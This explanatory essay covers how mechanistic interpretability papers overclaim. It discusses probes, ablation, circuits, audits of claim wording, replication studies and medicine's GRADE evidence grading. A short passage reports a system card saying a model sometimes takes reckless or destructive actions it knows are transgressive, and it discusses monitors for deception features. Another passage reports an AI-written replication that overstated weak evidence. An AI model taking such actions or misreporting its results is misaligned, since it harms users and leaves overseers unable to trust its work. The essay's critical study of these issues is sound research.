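# Grading schemes and reporting standards for mechanistic interpretability claims

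## What do interpretability papers claim, and how can they claim too much?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Engineers design how a network learns, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Training produces those rules by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers search the weights, and the signals that pass through them, for structure that a person can understand, then try to show that this structure produces the network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces its roots to work from the 1980s and earlier. Much current work concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

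Interpretability papers usually state their results in short claims, such as that a layer "represents" something or that a group of components is "the circuit" for a task. A paper overclaims when it states a conclusion stronger or broader than its reported evidence supports. This can happen even when the experiments are sound and the claim is made in good faith, and a reader who sees only the claim can't easily tell.

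Sentiment in film reviews makes a convenient example. Here are four sentences that a researcher might write about one layer of a language model, in rising order of strength:

1. A classifier can read sentiment from this layer.
2. Changing this layer changes the model's output.
3. This layer computes sentiment.
4. All language models do this.

### Reading sentiment from a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its activation. A stack of layers then updates these lists, with each layer computing something from the current lists and adding the result to them. Inside a layer, components called attention heads move information between tokens, while other blocks transform the information at each token separately. The model then uses the final list at the last token to compute how likely each possible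 next token is.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in these lists. They studied models from two openly available families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote template reviews in which the adjective and the verb were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"), and recorded the activation at the adjective. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. If h is the activation, the probe learns weights w and a constant b, and labels the word positive when w·h + b is above zero. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, with negative words towards one end and positive words towards the other. In the smallest GPT-2, four other methods found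 similar directions. Their cosine similarity with the probe's direction ranged from 0.79 to 0.99, where 1 means identical and a random direction scores near zero.

A probe's score measures how accurately a classifier can recover the property, and a good score supports the first sentence on the list. But a flexible enough classifier can score well on almost anything, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control task with random labels. The gap between the real and control scores is the informative number. A low score proves little, since a different probe might have succeeded.

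In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) derived eight directions in each of two Qwen2.5 models from texts labelled with emotions such as joy, anger and fear. They scored tweets along those directions and trained a probe on the scores. It classified 88.66% of tweets correctly in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. Probes that used random directions classified only 53% and 54% correctly, so the emotion directions clearly carry information about sentiment.

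### From correlation to cause

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it decodes, because an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation in human vision. Scientists can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see. A researcher who concludes from a probe alone that a model relies on sentiment is overclaiming, because the probe shows correlation, not cause.

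Supporting the second sentence requires an intervention. Ablation removes or neutralises a component and measures the effect on the output. Ablating a single direction w subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along w, leaving h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, say a favourable and an unfavourable review, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

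Tigges and colleagues used both ablation and patching. When they ablated a sentiment direction at every token and every layer of the largest Pythia model, accuracy on real film reviews fell from 100% to 62%. The starting accuracy was 100% because they had kept only reviews that the model already classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The patching results give more reason to doubt that a model uses whatever a probe can read from it. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, patching along the probe's direction flipped the predicted sentiment for 16.8% of real reviews, while patching along a direction trained specifically to change the output flipped it for 53.5%.

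Interventions also need to be compared with controls that disturb the activations by a similar amount. Khan and colleagues first removed the whole space spanned by their emotion directions. Accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger, against less than one point when they removed a random space with the same number of dimensions. But removing the emotion space also disturbed the activations far more. In the smaller model, it changed 4.66% of their squared magnitude, compared with 0.77% for random removal. After they scaled the emotion removal down to match, the extra loss was 2.39 and 1.10 points. A gentler intervention is expected to have a somewhat smaller effect, but only the scaled figures give a fair comparison. They still support the claim that changing this layer changes the output, but the effect is much smaller than the first figures suggested.

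Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this step with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to answer a question on the next. They attribute much of the problem to ambiguous verbs. "Encodes", for example, may mean only that a probe works, or that the model depends on what the probe found. They coded claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports.

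### From a mechanism to the only mechanism

A successful intervention does not by itself establish the claim "this layer computes sentiment." Layers add to a running list, so sentiment computed in layer 3 may still be in the list at layer 10. Patching the list there can change the output even if layer 10 contributed nothing.

Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and their best illustration comes from neuroscience. Abruptly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once by upsetting circuits further along, but the bird recovers its song if the region is permanently destroyed. In language models, later components partly compensate for an ablation, so ablating a component with a large role may have only a small effect. To justify saying that a layer "computes" something, a researcher has to specify the operation,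 derive from it which later quantities should change under a given perturbation and which should not, and then test those predictions.

Accounts of this sort often describe a circuit, a subset of the network's components that the researcher says carries out a particular task. The best-known circuit picks the right name to complete a sentence in GPT-2. Tigges and colleagues proposed a circuit of nine attention heads for their template reviews. Some heads read from the emotional words and write to the later word "movie". Others read from both "movie" and the emotional words, and write to the final position.

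A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own. Faithfulness scores usually measure sufficiency. The researcher replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit with neutral or mismatched values and measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues report, however, that many authors also require necessity before they call a circuit faithful. In their account, the typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, which leaves 20–40% to other components.

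Papers overclaim when they ignore that remainder and call a circuit "the circuit". As Joshi and colleagues point out, patching shows that changing some components is enough to shift the output. Other pathways may shift it equally well. In the study of the sentiment circuit, for example, swapping activations at the emotional words along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of predictions, while swapping them along all directions flipped 97%. The study looked almost exclusively at attention heads and acknowledged that it had probably missed some circuitry. It also found that ablating the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points in the largest Pythia model. The model therefore gathers sentiment at several places in the text and moves it through heads in several layers. It would be wrong to say that one layer computes it, even though every intervention on that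 layer might succeed.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. It is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while using few features at once. People, or other language models, then name each feature after the texts that activate it. The procedure measures how well a few features can rebuild the activation. Joshi and colleagues argue that many different dictionaries can do this about equally well, so a feature named "positive sentiment" need not be a unit the model itself uses, and automatic names can score well even on random structure.

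Careful work on a tiny network doesn't remove the problem either. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. One team published the algorithm it believed the networks had learned. A second team called that account incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete.

### From the tested inputs to all inputs

Every figure so far was measured on particular texts, and the choice of texts matters a great deal. When Tigges and colleagues patched along the probe's direction, they flipped 86.4% of predictions on their own template reviews but only 16.8% on real reviews. For the direction they had trained to change the output, the rate fell from 100% on the templates to 53.5% on real reviews. Someone who tested only the templates could have reported near-total control of sentiment, which would have been true of the test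 set but not of real reviews.

Khan and colleagues saw something similar between datasets. All four of their matched comparisons on tweets remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but none of the four on sentences from film reviews did. On the film-review sentences, the extra loss from removing the emotion space was 0.66 and 0.57 points. They note that the two samples differ in more than their source, so the drop may not be due to the kind of text.

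Selecting which reviews to test narrows the range further. Testing only on reviews that the model classifies correctly makes sense if the aim is to explain its successes, but the result then covers only those reviews. Any of the four sentences can be too broad in this way, even the weakest. For example, a classifier that detects sentiment from the activations of film reviews may fail on sarcasm or legal prose.

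### From one model to many

Supporting the fourth sentence requires testing other models and specifying what "this" refers to. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where different models learn the same algorithm, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They find the weak version better supported. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. A finding such as "the model gathers sentiment at punctuation marks" might therefore hold across many models with entirely different attention heads, while a claim about particular heads would not.

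For sentiment, the evidence is thin by this measure. Tigges and colleagues tested two families of small models, and their limitations section asks whether they had found a universal direction or only the main component of several directions used in different tasks. The Qwen2.5 experiments add a third family, with modest effects, but they are not a replication because they started from emotion directions. No number of tests can establish a claim about all models. A defensible claim names the models tested and does not count five sizes of one family as five independent confirmations.

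### Who relies on these claims

Academics can rerun one another's experiments on GPT-2, but regulators and outside safety teams often can't do this with the strongest commercial models because the developers keep the weights private. They depend on what the developers write, some of which now rests on interpretability. Anthropic tried several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". A regulator would want to know what kind of evidence supports "aware". If a classifier can detect a signal of transgression in the activations, a monitor could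 watch for it, and if the signal also influences what the model does next, altering it might change the model's behavior.

False reassurance is the greater danger. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that drives deception, and declares the model safer. The team has missed a feature that does drive deception but has a harmless-looking description. They want researchers to report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no deception circuit exists.

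### Grades, disclosure and checking

A grading scheme assigns a claim to a level according to the evidence for it. For example, "this layer computes sentiment" would stay at a low level until somebody tested the layer's role. The levels that Joshi and colleagues use to code claims are already close to a grading scheme. A reporting standard applies to the paper and lists what authors must state, whatever their results. The protocol in Barez and colleagues is close to such a standard. Under it, authors name the model, layers and behaviour, compare against baselines such as random directions, and report failures along with favourable numbers. A reporting standard would normally also include a scope declaration, which states the models, inputs and tasks that a claim covers. Reforms of the review process change who checks claims, for example by bringing in outside auditors or replication teams.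 Lan and colleagues have called for a shared platform to track and audit interpretability claims across papers.

Tigges and colleagues disclosed much of what a reporting standard would require, including the model sizes. They also said that they had neglected components other than attention heads and had probably missed some circuitry. Someone who read only the abstract would see almost none of this. A grade printed beside the claim would be harder to overlook, but somebody has to assign it, and authors who grade their own work have an interest in grading it highly.

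## How often do published claims outrun their evidence?

Grades and reporting standards would take up authors' and reviewers' time, which is easier to justify if overclaiming is common. Two teams tried to measure how common it is in 2026. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the experiments behind them. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Both teams reported high rates, but the rates depend heavily on who did the coding and what they read.

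### Pearl's three rungs

Joshi and colleagues measure claims against Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Let h be an activation inside a model and y the model's output. An association claim is that p(y | h) differs from p(y). For an intervention claim, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h̃ and checks how the output changes. Pearl writes the resulting output distribution as p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks a value the researcher imposed.

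The counterfactual rung concerns what would have happened on one particular run. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A counterfactual question is whether it would have answered "Rome" on that same run if layer 5 had held the activation it holds for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's three-step method for answering such questions, the researcher infers from the observed run whatever unrecorded factors shaped it, changes the activation, and works out the new output while holding those factors fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second of these steps, and that most claims interpretability researchers phrase as counterfactuals are claims about interventions.

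That is open to dispute. If a network runs without randomness, its input and weights fix every activation, and anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It's not obvious what unrecorded factors remain. Joshi and colleagues' own list of open research questions includes when patching amounts to a counterfactual test.

### Scoring a claim

In their pilot study, each claim receives two numbers from 1 to 3. The method rung depends on the experiment. Probes score 1, ablation and activation patching score 2, and tests that rule out any alternative mechanism score 3. The claim rung depends on the wording. "Correlates with" and "is decodable from" score 1, "causally affects" and "mediates" score 2, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" score 3. The gap score is

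max(0, claim rung − method rung).

Suppose researchers train a probe on film reviews and conclude that "this layer encodes sentiment". The probe scores 1 and "encodes" scores 3, so the gap is 2. If they also ablate the sentiment direction and the output changes, the method rung rises to 2 and the gap falls to 1. They could instead keep only the probe and write that sentiment "is decodable from this layer", which would leave no gap. Writing "may encode" wouldn't narrow the gap, because the coders scored a hedged claim by its underlying verb and recorded the hedge only as lower confidence in their own judgement.

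Joshi and colleagues applied this to 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, drawn from the main machine learning and language processing conferences, their workshops and preprint servers. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. Of 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) went beyond their evidence, 76 by one rung and 23 (12.4%) by two, the maximum. The other 86 had no gap. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the result. Rates averaged 64% for papers that proposed circuits and 35% for applied papers, but these groups had only 16 and 7 papers.

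Observation alone supported 36 of the study's claims and interventions supported the other 150, so none used a method on the top rung. Any claim with a top-rung verb therefore scored a gap, however good its experiments were. The 12.4% figure also understates how common two-rung gaps are among observational claims. Such a gap requires a top-rung verb supported only by observation, so all 23 occur among the 36 observational claims and make up nearly two thirds of them. How serious this is depends on whether those verbs really belong on the top rung.

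### Where does "encodes" belong?

Joshi and colleagues classify the word "encodes" inconsistently. Their paper ends with a checklist for matching wording to methods, which gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. But the codebook behind the 53.5% figure puts "encodes" on the top rung. An author who ran only a probe and wrote "encodes" would pass the checklist if they filled it in honestly. The pilot's coders would give the same sentence the largest possible gap between claim and evidence.

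"The circuit" has a similar problem. In their discussion of circuit discovery, Joshi and colleagues say that when one circuit is called "the mechanism", the experiment is on the right rung but hasn't ruled out rival circuits. They don't consider this a mismatch between rungs, but the codebook scores the phrase as a one-rung gap. Interchange interventions, which swap part of the activation between two inputs to test a proposed causal model, are also classified inconsistently, on the intervention rung in the codebook and the counterfactual rung in the checklist.

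Joshi and colleagues tested how much conventional phrasing matters. They excused 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a customary verb, and the overall rate fell to 47.0%. Twelve seems low, because nearly every phrase on the codebook's top rung uses one or the other. The rate might fall much further if "encodes" moved to the bottom rung, where the checklist puts it.

There is still a case for the strict reading, because a policy-maker who reads the abstract may not know how loosely researchers use "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say they chose to measure what such a reader could conclude, whatever the authors meant. On that basis, the 53.5% is a rate of possible misreading. It would equal the rate of overclaiming only if the stronger reading were always correct.

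### Language models as coders

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the primary annotator, read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs. People wrote the rung definitions, reviewed worked examples from five calibration papers, and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. About 84% of those claims needed no correction. Most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the model had missed an intervention.

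Joshi and colleagues then gave the same 186 claims and codebook to seven models, including Opus 4.5 again. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Before seeing the data, they had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. The models passed it on method rungs, at 0.66, but not on claim rungs, at 0.56. All seven agreed on the claim rung in only about a third of cases.

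The result depends heavily on which model codes the claims. The share of claims with a gap was 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 and 65.6% with Mistral Large. Even with Opus 4.5 alone, it was 53.5% in the original session, which included tools and human oversight, and 41.9% with a single fixed prompt. The study's 95% confidence interval for the headline figure, roughly 44% to 63%, reflects the choice of papers but not the choice of coder, so the real uncertainty is wider. The median of the seven models is 50.5%, which fits the study's summary of "roughly half", but the models all used the same questionable codebook, and taking the median doesn't correct any errors it introduces.

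All of these agreement figures compare models with other models. The models probably learned from many of the same interpretability papers, and Joshi and colleagues warn that this could inflate agreement. People adjudicated about 25 claims from the calibration papers, too few to show how human experts would have coded the whole set.

Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. One of their calibration papers described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, a stronger claim than any single method it used could support, and scored gaps of up to two rungs. Several groups had nevertheless replicated its findings independently.

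The score also misses claims that are too broad for their evidence, because it measures only how strong a claim is. "Sentiment is decodable in all language models" would score zero if the evidence were a probe on one small model. Joshi and colleagues mention claims that go beyond the tested inputs as a common pattern, so a count that included breadth might well be higher.

### Looking for stated assumptions

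Lin and Liu argue that authors leave their identification assumptions unstated and offer a performance score instead, a practice Lin and Liu call "validation metric substitution". An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment to establish the causal claim drawn from it. For example, if patching a component changes the output, that shows the component's normal role only if the patch hasn't activated a pathway that is usually inactive. A circuit may reproduce most of the model's behaviour, and so earn a high faithfulness score, without being the route the model normally uses.

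The first audit was of ten papers, chosen to cover four methodological traditions. One coder searched each paper's abstract and main text and judged four things. Two people then independently coded 30 papers with the same rubric. The table gives the counts from the ten papers and the agreement between coders on the 30.

| What the coders judged | Ten papers | Raw agreement (30 papers) | Cohen's kappa (30 papers) |
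|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 8 imply causation; 2 state it without naming a basis | 80% | 0.56 |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 have a dedicated section; 6 discuss some; 4 discuss none | 57% | 0.26 |
| A test that could count against the claim | 0 full; 3 partial; 7 none | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation score in place of an assumption | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

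Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between two coders for chance. It equals (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the share of papers on which the coders agree and C is the share expected by chance. For identification assumptions, the coders agreed on 57% of papers, only a little more than the roughly 42% expected by chance.

The larger audit found that 0 of 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions. The count could hardly have been higher, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and methodological tradition, and an abstract can't contain a section of the main text. Lin and Liu defend the method by arguing that abstracts are the part of a paper most visible to readers and reviewers. That is a fair reason to study how authors word abstracts, but the method can't show what they wrote in the rest of the paper.

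The same limit affects the count of validation scores. Lin and Liu report substitution in 19 of the 30 papers with disagreements settled strictly, and in 26 with them settled permissively. But a paper that gave a faithfulness score in its abstract and listed its assumptions on page four could easily count as a substitution. One of them later audited 20 of these papers, but again used only the abstracts.

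Another human coder later coded the 30 records. Agreement with the earlier strict codes was 0.08 for assumptions, which is close to chance, and 0.25 for validation scores. Lin and Liu suggest that the low agreement on assumptions strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. They may be right, but a vague rubric would produce the same disagreement, and so would asking people to judge a paper's assumptions from its abstract.

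The audit of ten papers is better evidence on this point, since its coder did search the main text. The lack of dedicated sections may well be general, because machine learning researchers never adopted the economists' convention of stating how they identify a causal effect. But requiring a dedicated section is a demanding test, and six of the ten papers did discuss some of their assumptions. With ten hand-picked papers and one coder, the audit shows that some prominent papers don't follow this convention. It can't show how many causal claims would fail if researchers spelled out their assumptions.

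### Checking the audit against the audited papers

Lin and Liu also misdescribe some of the papers they criticise. They write that Wang and colleagues (2023), who found the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right name, patched ten attention heads. The circuit has 26 heads in seven functional classes, as Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) correctly state in *The Story is Not the Science*. Lin and Liu add that Wang and colleagues "never engaged" with the possibility of parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues report backup heads that take over when the main ones are ablated, and Joshi and colleagues cite their paper to support the point that several pathways may produce the same behaviour.

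Two other descriptions are wrong or confused. Lin and Liu say that Bricken and colleagues (2023) studied features in GPT-2 in Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders, but the model was a small one-layer transformer. They also say that Makelov and colleagues (2024) assumed the subspace they patched was the only cause of the effect. Elsewhere, Lin and Liu rightly praise the same paper for showing that this assumption can fail.

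Most of these slips don't change the counts, but the one about backup heads might. Lin and Liu recorded no test in that paper that could count against its claim, but evidence that other heads can take over the task is at least relevant to whether the circuit is the only way the model can do it. Lin and Liu have released their reasons for each code, so other researchers can challenge individual entries.

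### Rerunning the experiments

Somebody has to run a paper's code to find out whether its results hold up, because categorizing the claims in its text can't show this. Bai and colleagues built an AI agent that reruns interpretability projects and checks them against a list, which includes whether the code works, whether a fresh run gives the same result, and whether the conclusions match the recorded data. Of the 30 projects they tested, over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion without adequate support or a key result without any measure of uncertainty.

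These figures are less alarming than they look. An AI research agent produced 20 of the 30 projects, and human researchers produced the other ten. A single failed item counted against a project, and the agent that checked the projects ran every check three times and recorded a pass only if all three runs passed. The problems that Bai and colleagues describe in human projects include missing scripts for a reported experiment and a corrupted notebook file, which stop other people from checking a claim but don't make it too strong. The clearest overclaim came from an AI-written replication of the GPT-2 name circuit. The AI wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's performance.

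The agent agreed with human judges on more than 80% of items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that people found and raised 51 more. However, the judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge.

Even when the code runs without error, a result can also depend on choices that the paper barely mentions. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using the same GPT-2 task and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, with each setting taken from a published implementation, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule then summarized each circuit in a short statement of which layers mattered most and how widely the circuit was spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, identified early layers as the most important,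 while the next most common, from 28.5%, identified late ones.

Part of that disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits did worse in the same comparison, so the method does find something. Even so, a researcher could run one of these analyses, write a carefully worded sentence about late layers and receive a gap score of zero, while a colleague with equally defensible settings would identify early layers. Mahale studied one small model and one task, so the result shows that this kind of overclaiming is possible, but not how common it is.

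Replications of individual findings are still scarce. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce, in open models, the finding that when a language model finishes a line of verse, it has already chosen the rhyming word for the next line. The replicators obtained a similar curve when they intervened on the model, but no probe recovered the planned word at the line break, so they reproduced the effect but not the proposed mechanism. They used small models, so the original finding may still hold for the larger model it was based on. They also had to guess at settings, because the original report gave neither the strength of its interventions nor the baseline probabilities.

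*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a proposal for a replication team, states that nobody had systematically reviewed and verified empirical AI safety papers. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point to one group, Second Look Research, that aims to replicate such work centrally. They also built a tool that uses a language model to check a written circuit explanation against a list of requirements, but demonstrate it on only one toy example. Joshi and colleagues searched for replications of the claims in their sample and coded what they found, but they report no overall replication rate, and nobody seems to have published one for the field.

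### A missing baseline

This evidence suggests that interpretability papers often use causal language that a reader could take to mean more than the experiments established. The share may be anywhere from a third to two thirds in the papers that Joshi and colleagues sampled, but their sample wasn't random. We don't know how many claims are false or would fail under another reasonable analysis. A better count would need a random sample of full papers, several human coders and a separate score for breadth. Medical researchers have similarly had people read trial reports to count spin.

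Without a firm baseline, reforms are also hard to evaluate. If a new standard cut the true rate by ten points, switching the annotating model could hide the improvement, since the models in the pilot differed by up to 31 points. Even with the same coder throughout, authors could lower their gap scores by replacing "encodes" with "is decodable from", which would help readers but wouldn't strengthen the experiments.

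## How does medicine grade evidence, and where do mechanisms fit?

Medical researchers have graded evidence for decades, and some proposals for interpretability copy their best-known scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group began work on it in 2000, partly because doctors faced a confusing number of rival grading systems. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it. The full guidance runs to many articles, so *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt et al., 2025) begins a seven-part series that reduces it to the essential judgements.

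### Rating a body of evidence

Reviewers begin with a question that names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, among patients who catch pneumonia outside hospital, do corticosteroids reduce deaths compared with no corticosteroids? Reviewers then collect the relevant studies, usually pool the results in a meta-analysis, and rate their certainty in the conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low.

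The rating applies to a conclusion and all the evidence for it, not to a single paper. Reviewers rate the evidence for each important outcome separately. The same trials might give high certainty about survival, which is easy to record, but low certainty about quality of life if many patients stopped returning the questionnaires.

Randomised trials start with a high rating because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. Observational studies start with a low rating because doctors and patients choose the treatment, and the people who receive it may have been healthier or sicker to begin with. Statistical adjustment can reduce that problem but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

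Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies may have shifted the results, for example if the people assessing patients knew who had taken the drug.
- Imprecision: the studies included too few patients or events to pin down the effect.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and reviewers can't explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies don't match the question, perhaps because they enrolled younger patients or measured a blood test instead of a symptom.
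- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

Publication bias can be severe. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive.

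The full version of GRADE also has three reasons to raise a rating, which mainly help observational studies: a large effect, a dose-response gradient (more treatment, more effect), and a situation in which any remaining bias would have worked against the observed result, as when a drug appears to help even though doctors gave it to the sickest patients. Core GRADE keeps only the first two. Reviewers using it consider raising the rating one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which would justify one level. Gradients are easier to misread. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

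### Steroids for pneumonia

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the pneumonia question to explain imprecision. A meta-analysis of randomised trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with corticosteroids, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The evidence starts at high certainty. If the reviewers have no concerns about bias, inconsistency, indirectness or missing studies, only imprecision could lower that rating.

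The reviewers must now decide what they are claiming. If they claim only that corticosteroids reduce deaths, the threshold is zero, and certainty stays high because the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. If they claim that the reduction is important, they must say how large an important reduction would be. This threshold is called the minimal important difference, and it should reflect what patients care about. With a threshold of 10 deaths per 1,000, certainty drops to moderate because the interval includes reductions as small as 6. With a threshold of 5, certainty stays high.

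So one set of trials can receive two grades, with the more ambitious claim getting the lower one. GRADE also assigns wording to each grade, so readers can tell the grade from the hedge. At high certainty reviewers write that a treatment "improves" an outcome, at moderate that it "likely improves" it, and at low that it "may improve" it. At very low they write that they are very uncertain. Joshi and colleagues treated hedges in almost the opposite way when they coded interpretability claims, since adding "may" did not reduce the gap.

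The system requires more judgment than it appears to, though. Another meta-analysis compared reduced and standard doses of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. It found 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 on the reduced dose, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, Guyatt and colleagues lower the rating two levels, to low. They advise reviewers who can't decide between lowering it one level or two to ask whether "likely" or "may" sounds like the right message. This advice is sensible in practice but partly circular, because the grade is supposed to determine the wording.

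Reviewers have to make similar judgements about bias. A review of corticosteroids and length of hospital stay included three trials at low risk of bias, with 1,288 patients, and six at high risk, with 359. Patients given corticosteroids went home one day sooner in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days sooner in the high-risk ones. The reviewers based their conclusion on the low-risk trials alone and didn't lower their rating of the evidence, which gave them a smaller effect that they could state with more confidence.

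Guideline panels decide separately whether to recommend a treatment, so a high rating doesn't mean that doctors should prescribe it. Their recommendations are strong or conditional, for or against. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) say that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, but panels also weigh harms and patients' preferences. A panel could be highly certain that a drug has a small benefit and still recommend it only conditionally, because many patients would not think the benefit worth the side effects. In interpretability, how certain researchers are that a circuit exists is likewise a separate question from whether a company should rely on it to monitor a model.

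### Why mechanisms rank low

None of the steps so far required anyone to know how corticosteroids work. Earlier guidance gave biology a more visible place. In a 1965 lecture, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the order of events, a dose-response gradient, biological plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. People often call these the Bradford Hill criteria, but he declined to turn them into rules. He held that none could settle the question alone and that none was indispensable. He was especially wary of requiring plausibility, since what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time.

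GRADE keeps strength and gradient as reasons to raise a rating, but not plausibility. In the foreword to *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, by Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues (2018), the pharmacologist Michael Rawlins complains that no method of appraising medical evidence he knows of includes mechanisms.

One well-known method does include them, but at the bottom. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine 2011 Levels of Evidence*, rank the evidence on whether a treatment helps as follows:

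1. A systematic review of randomised trials, or randomised trials within a single patient.
2. A randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect.
3. A controlled study without randomisation.
4. Case series, case-control studies and comparisons with past patients.
5. Mechanism-based reasoning.

Reviewers can move evidence up or down these levels based on its quality and the size of the effect. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine first produced levels in 1998 to help doctors find suitable evidence quickly. It acknowledges that people have used such hierarchies "somewhat inflexibly".

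Mechanism-based reasoning means inferring that a treatment will help from knowledge of how the body works, without testing whether it does. It has a poor record. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, which doctors adopted for covid-19 on indirect evidence. Guyatt and colleagues are also wary of surrogate outcomes, such as bone density instead of fractures, because treatments that improve the surrogate often fail to help the patient. Early studies of new drugs for patients with kidney failure measured calcium and phosphate instead of fractures and heart attacks, and Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating of that evidence by two levels.

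Yet the same paper describes a case where laboratory evidence overrode randomised trials. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The antibodies worked by binding to the virus's spike protein. When the omicron variant arrived with a different spike, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Although nobody had run new trials, the guideline panel decided that the old ones now gave only very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs.

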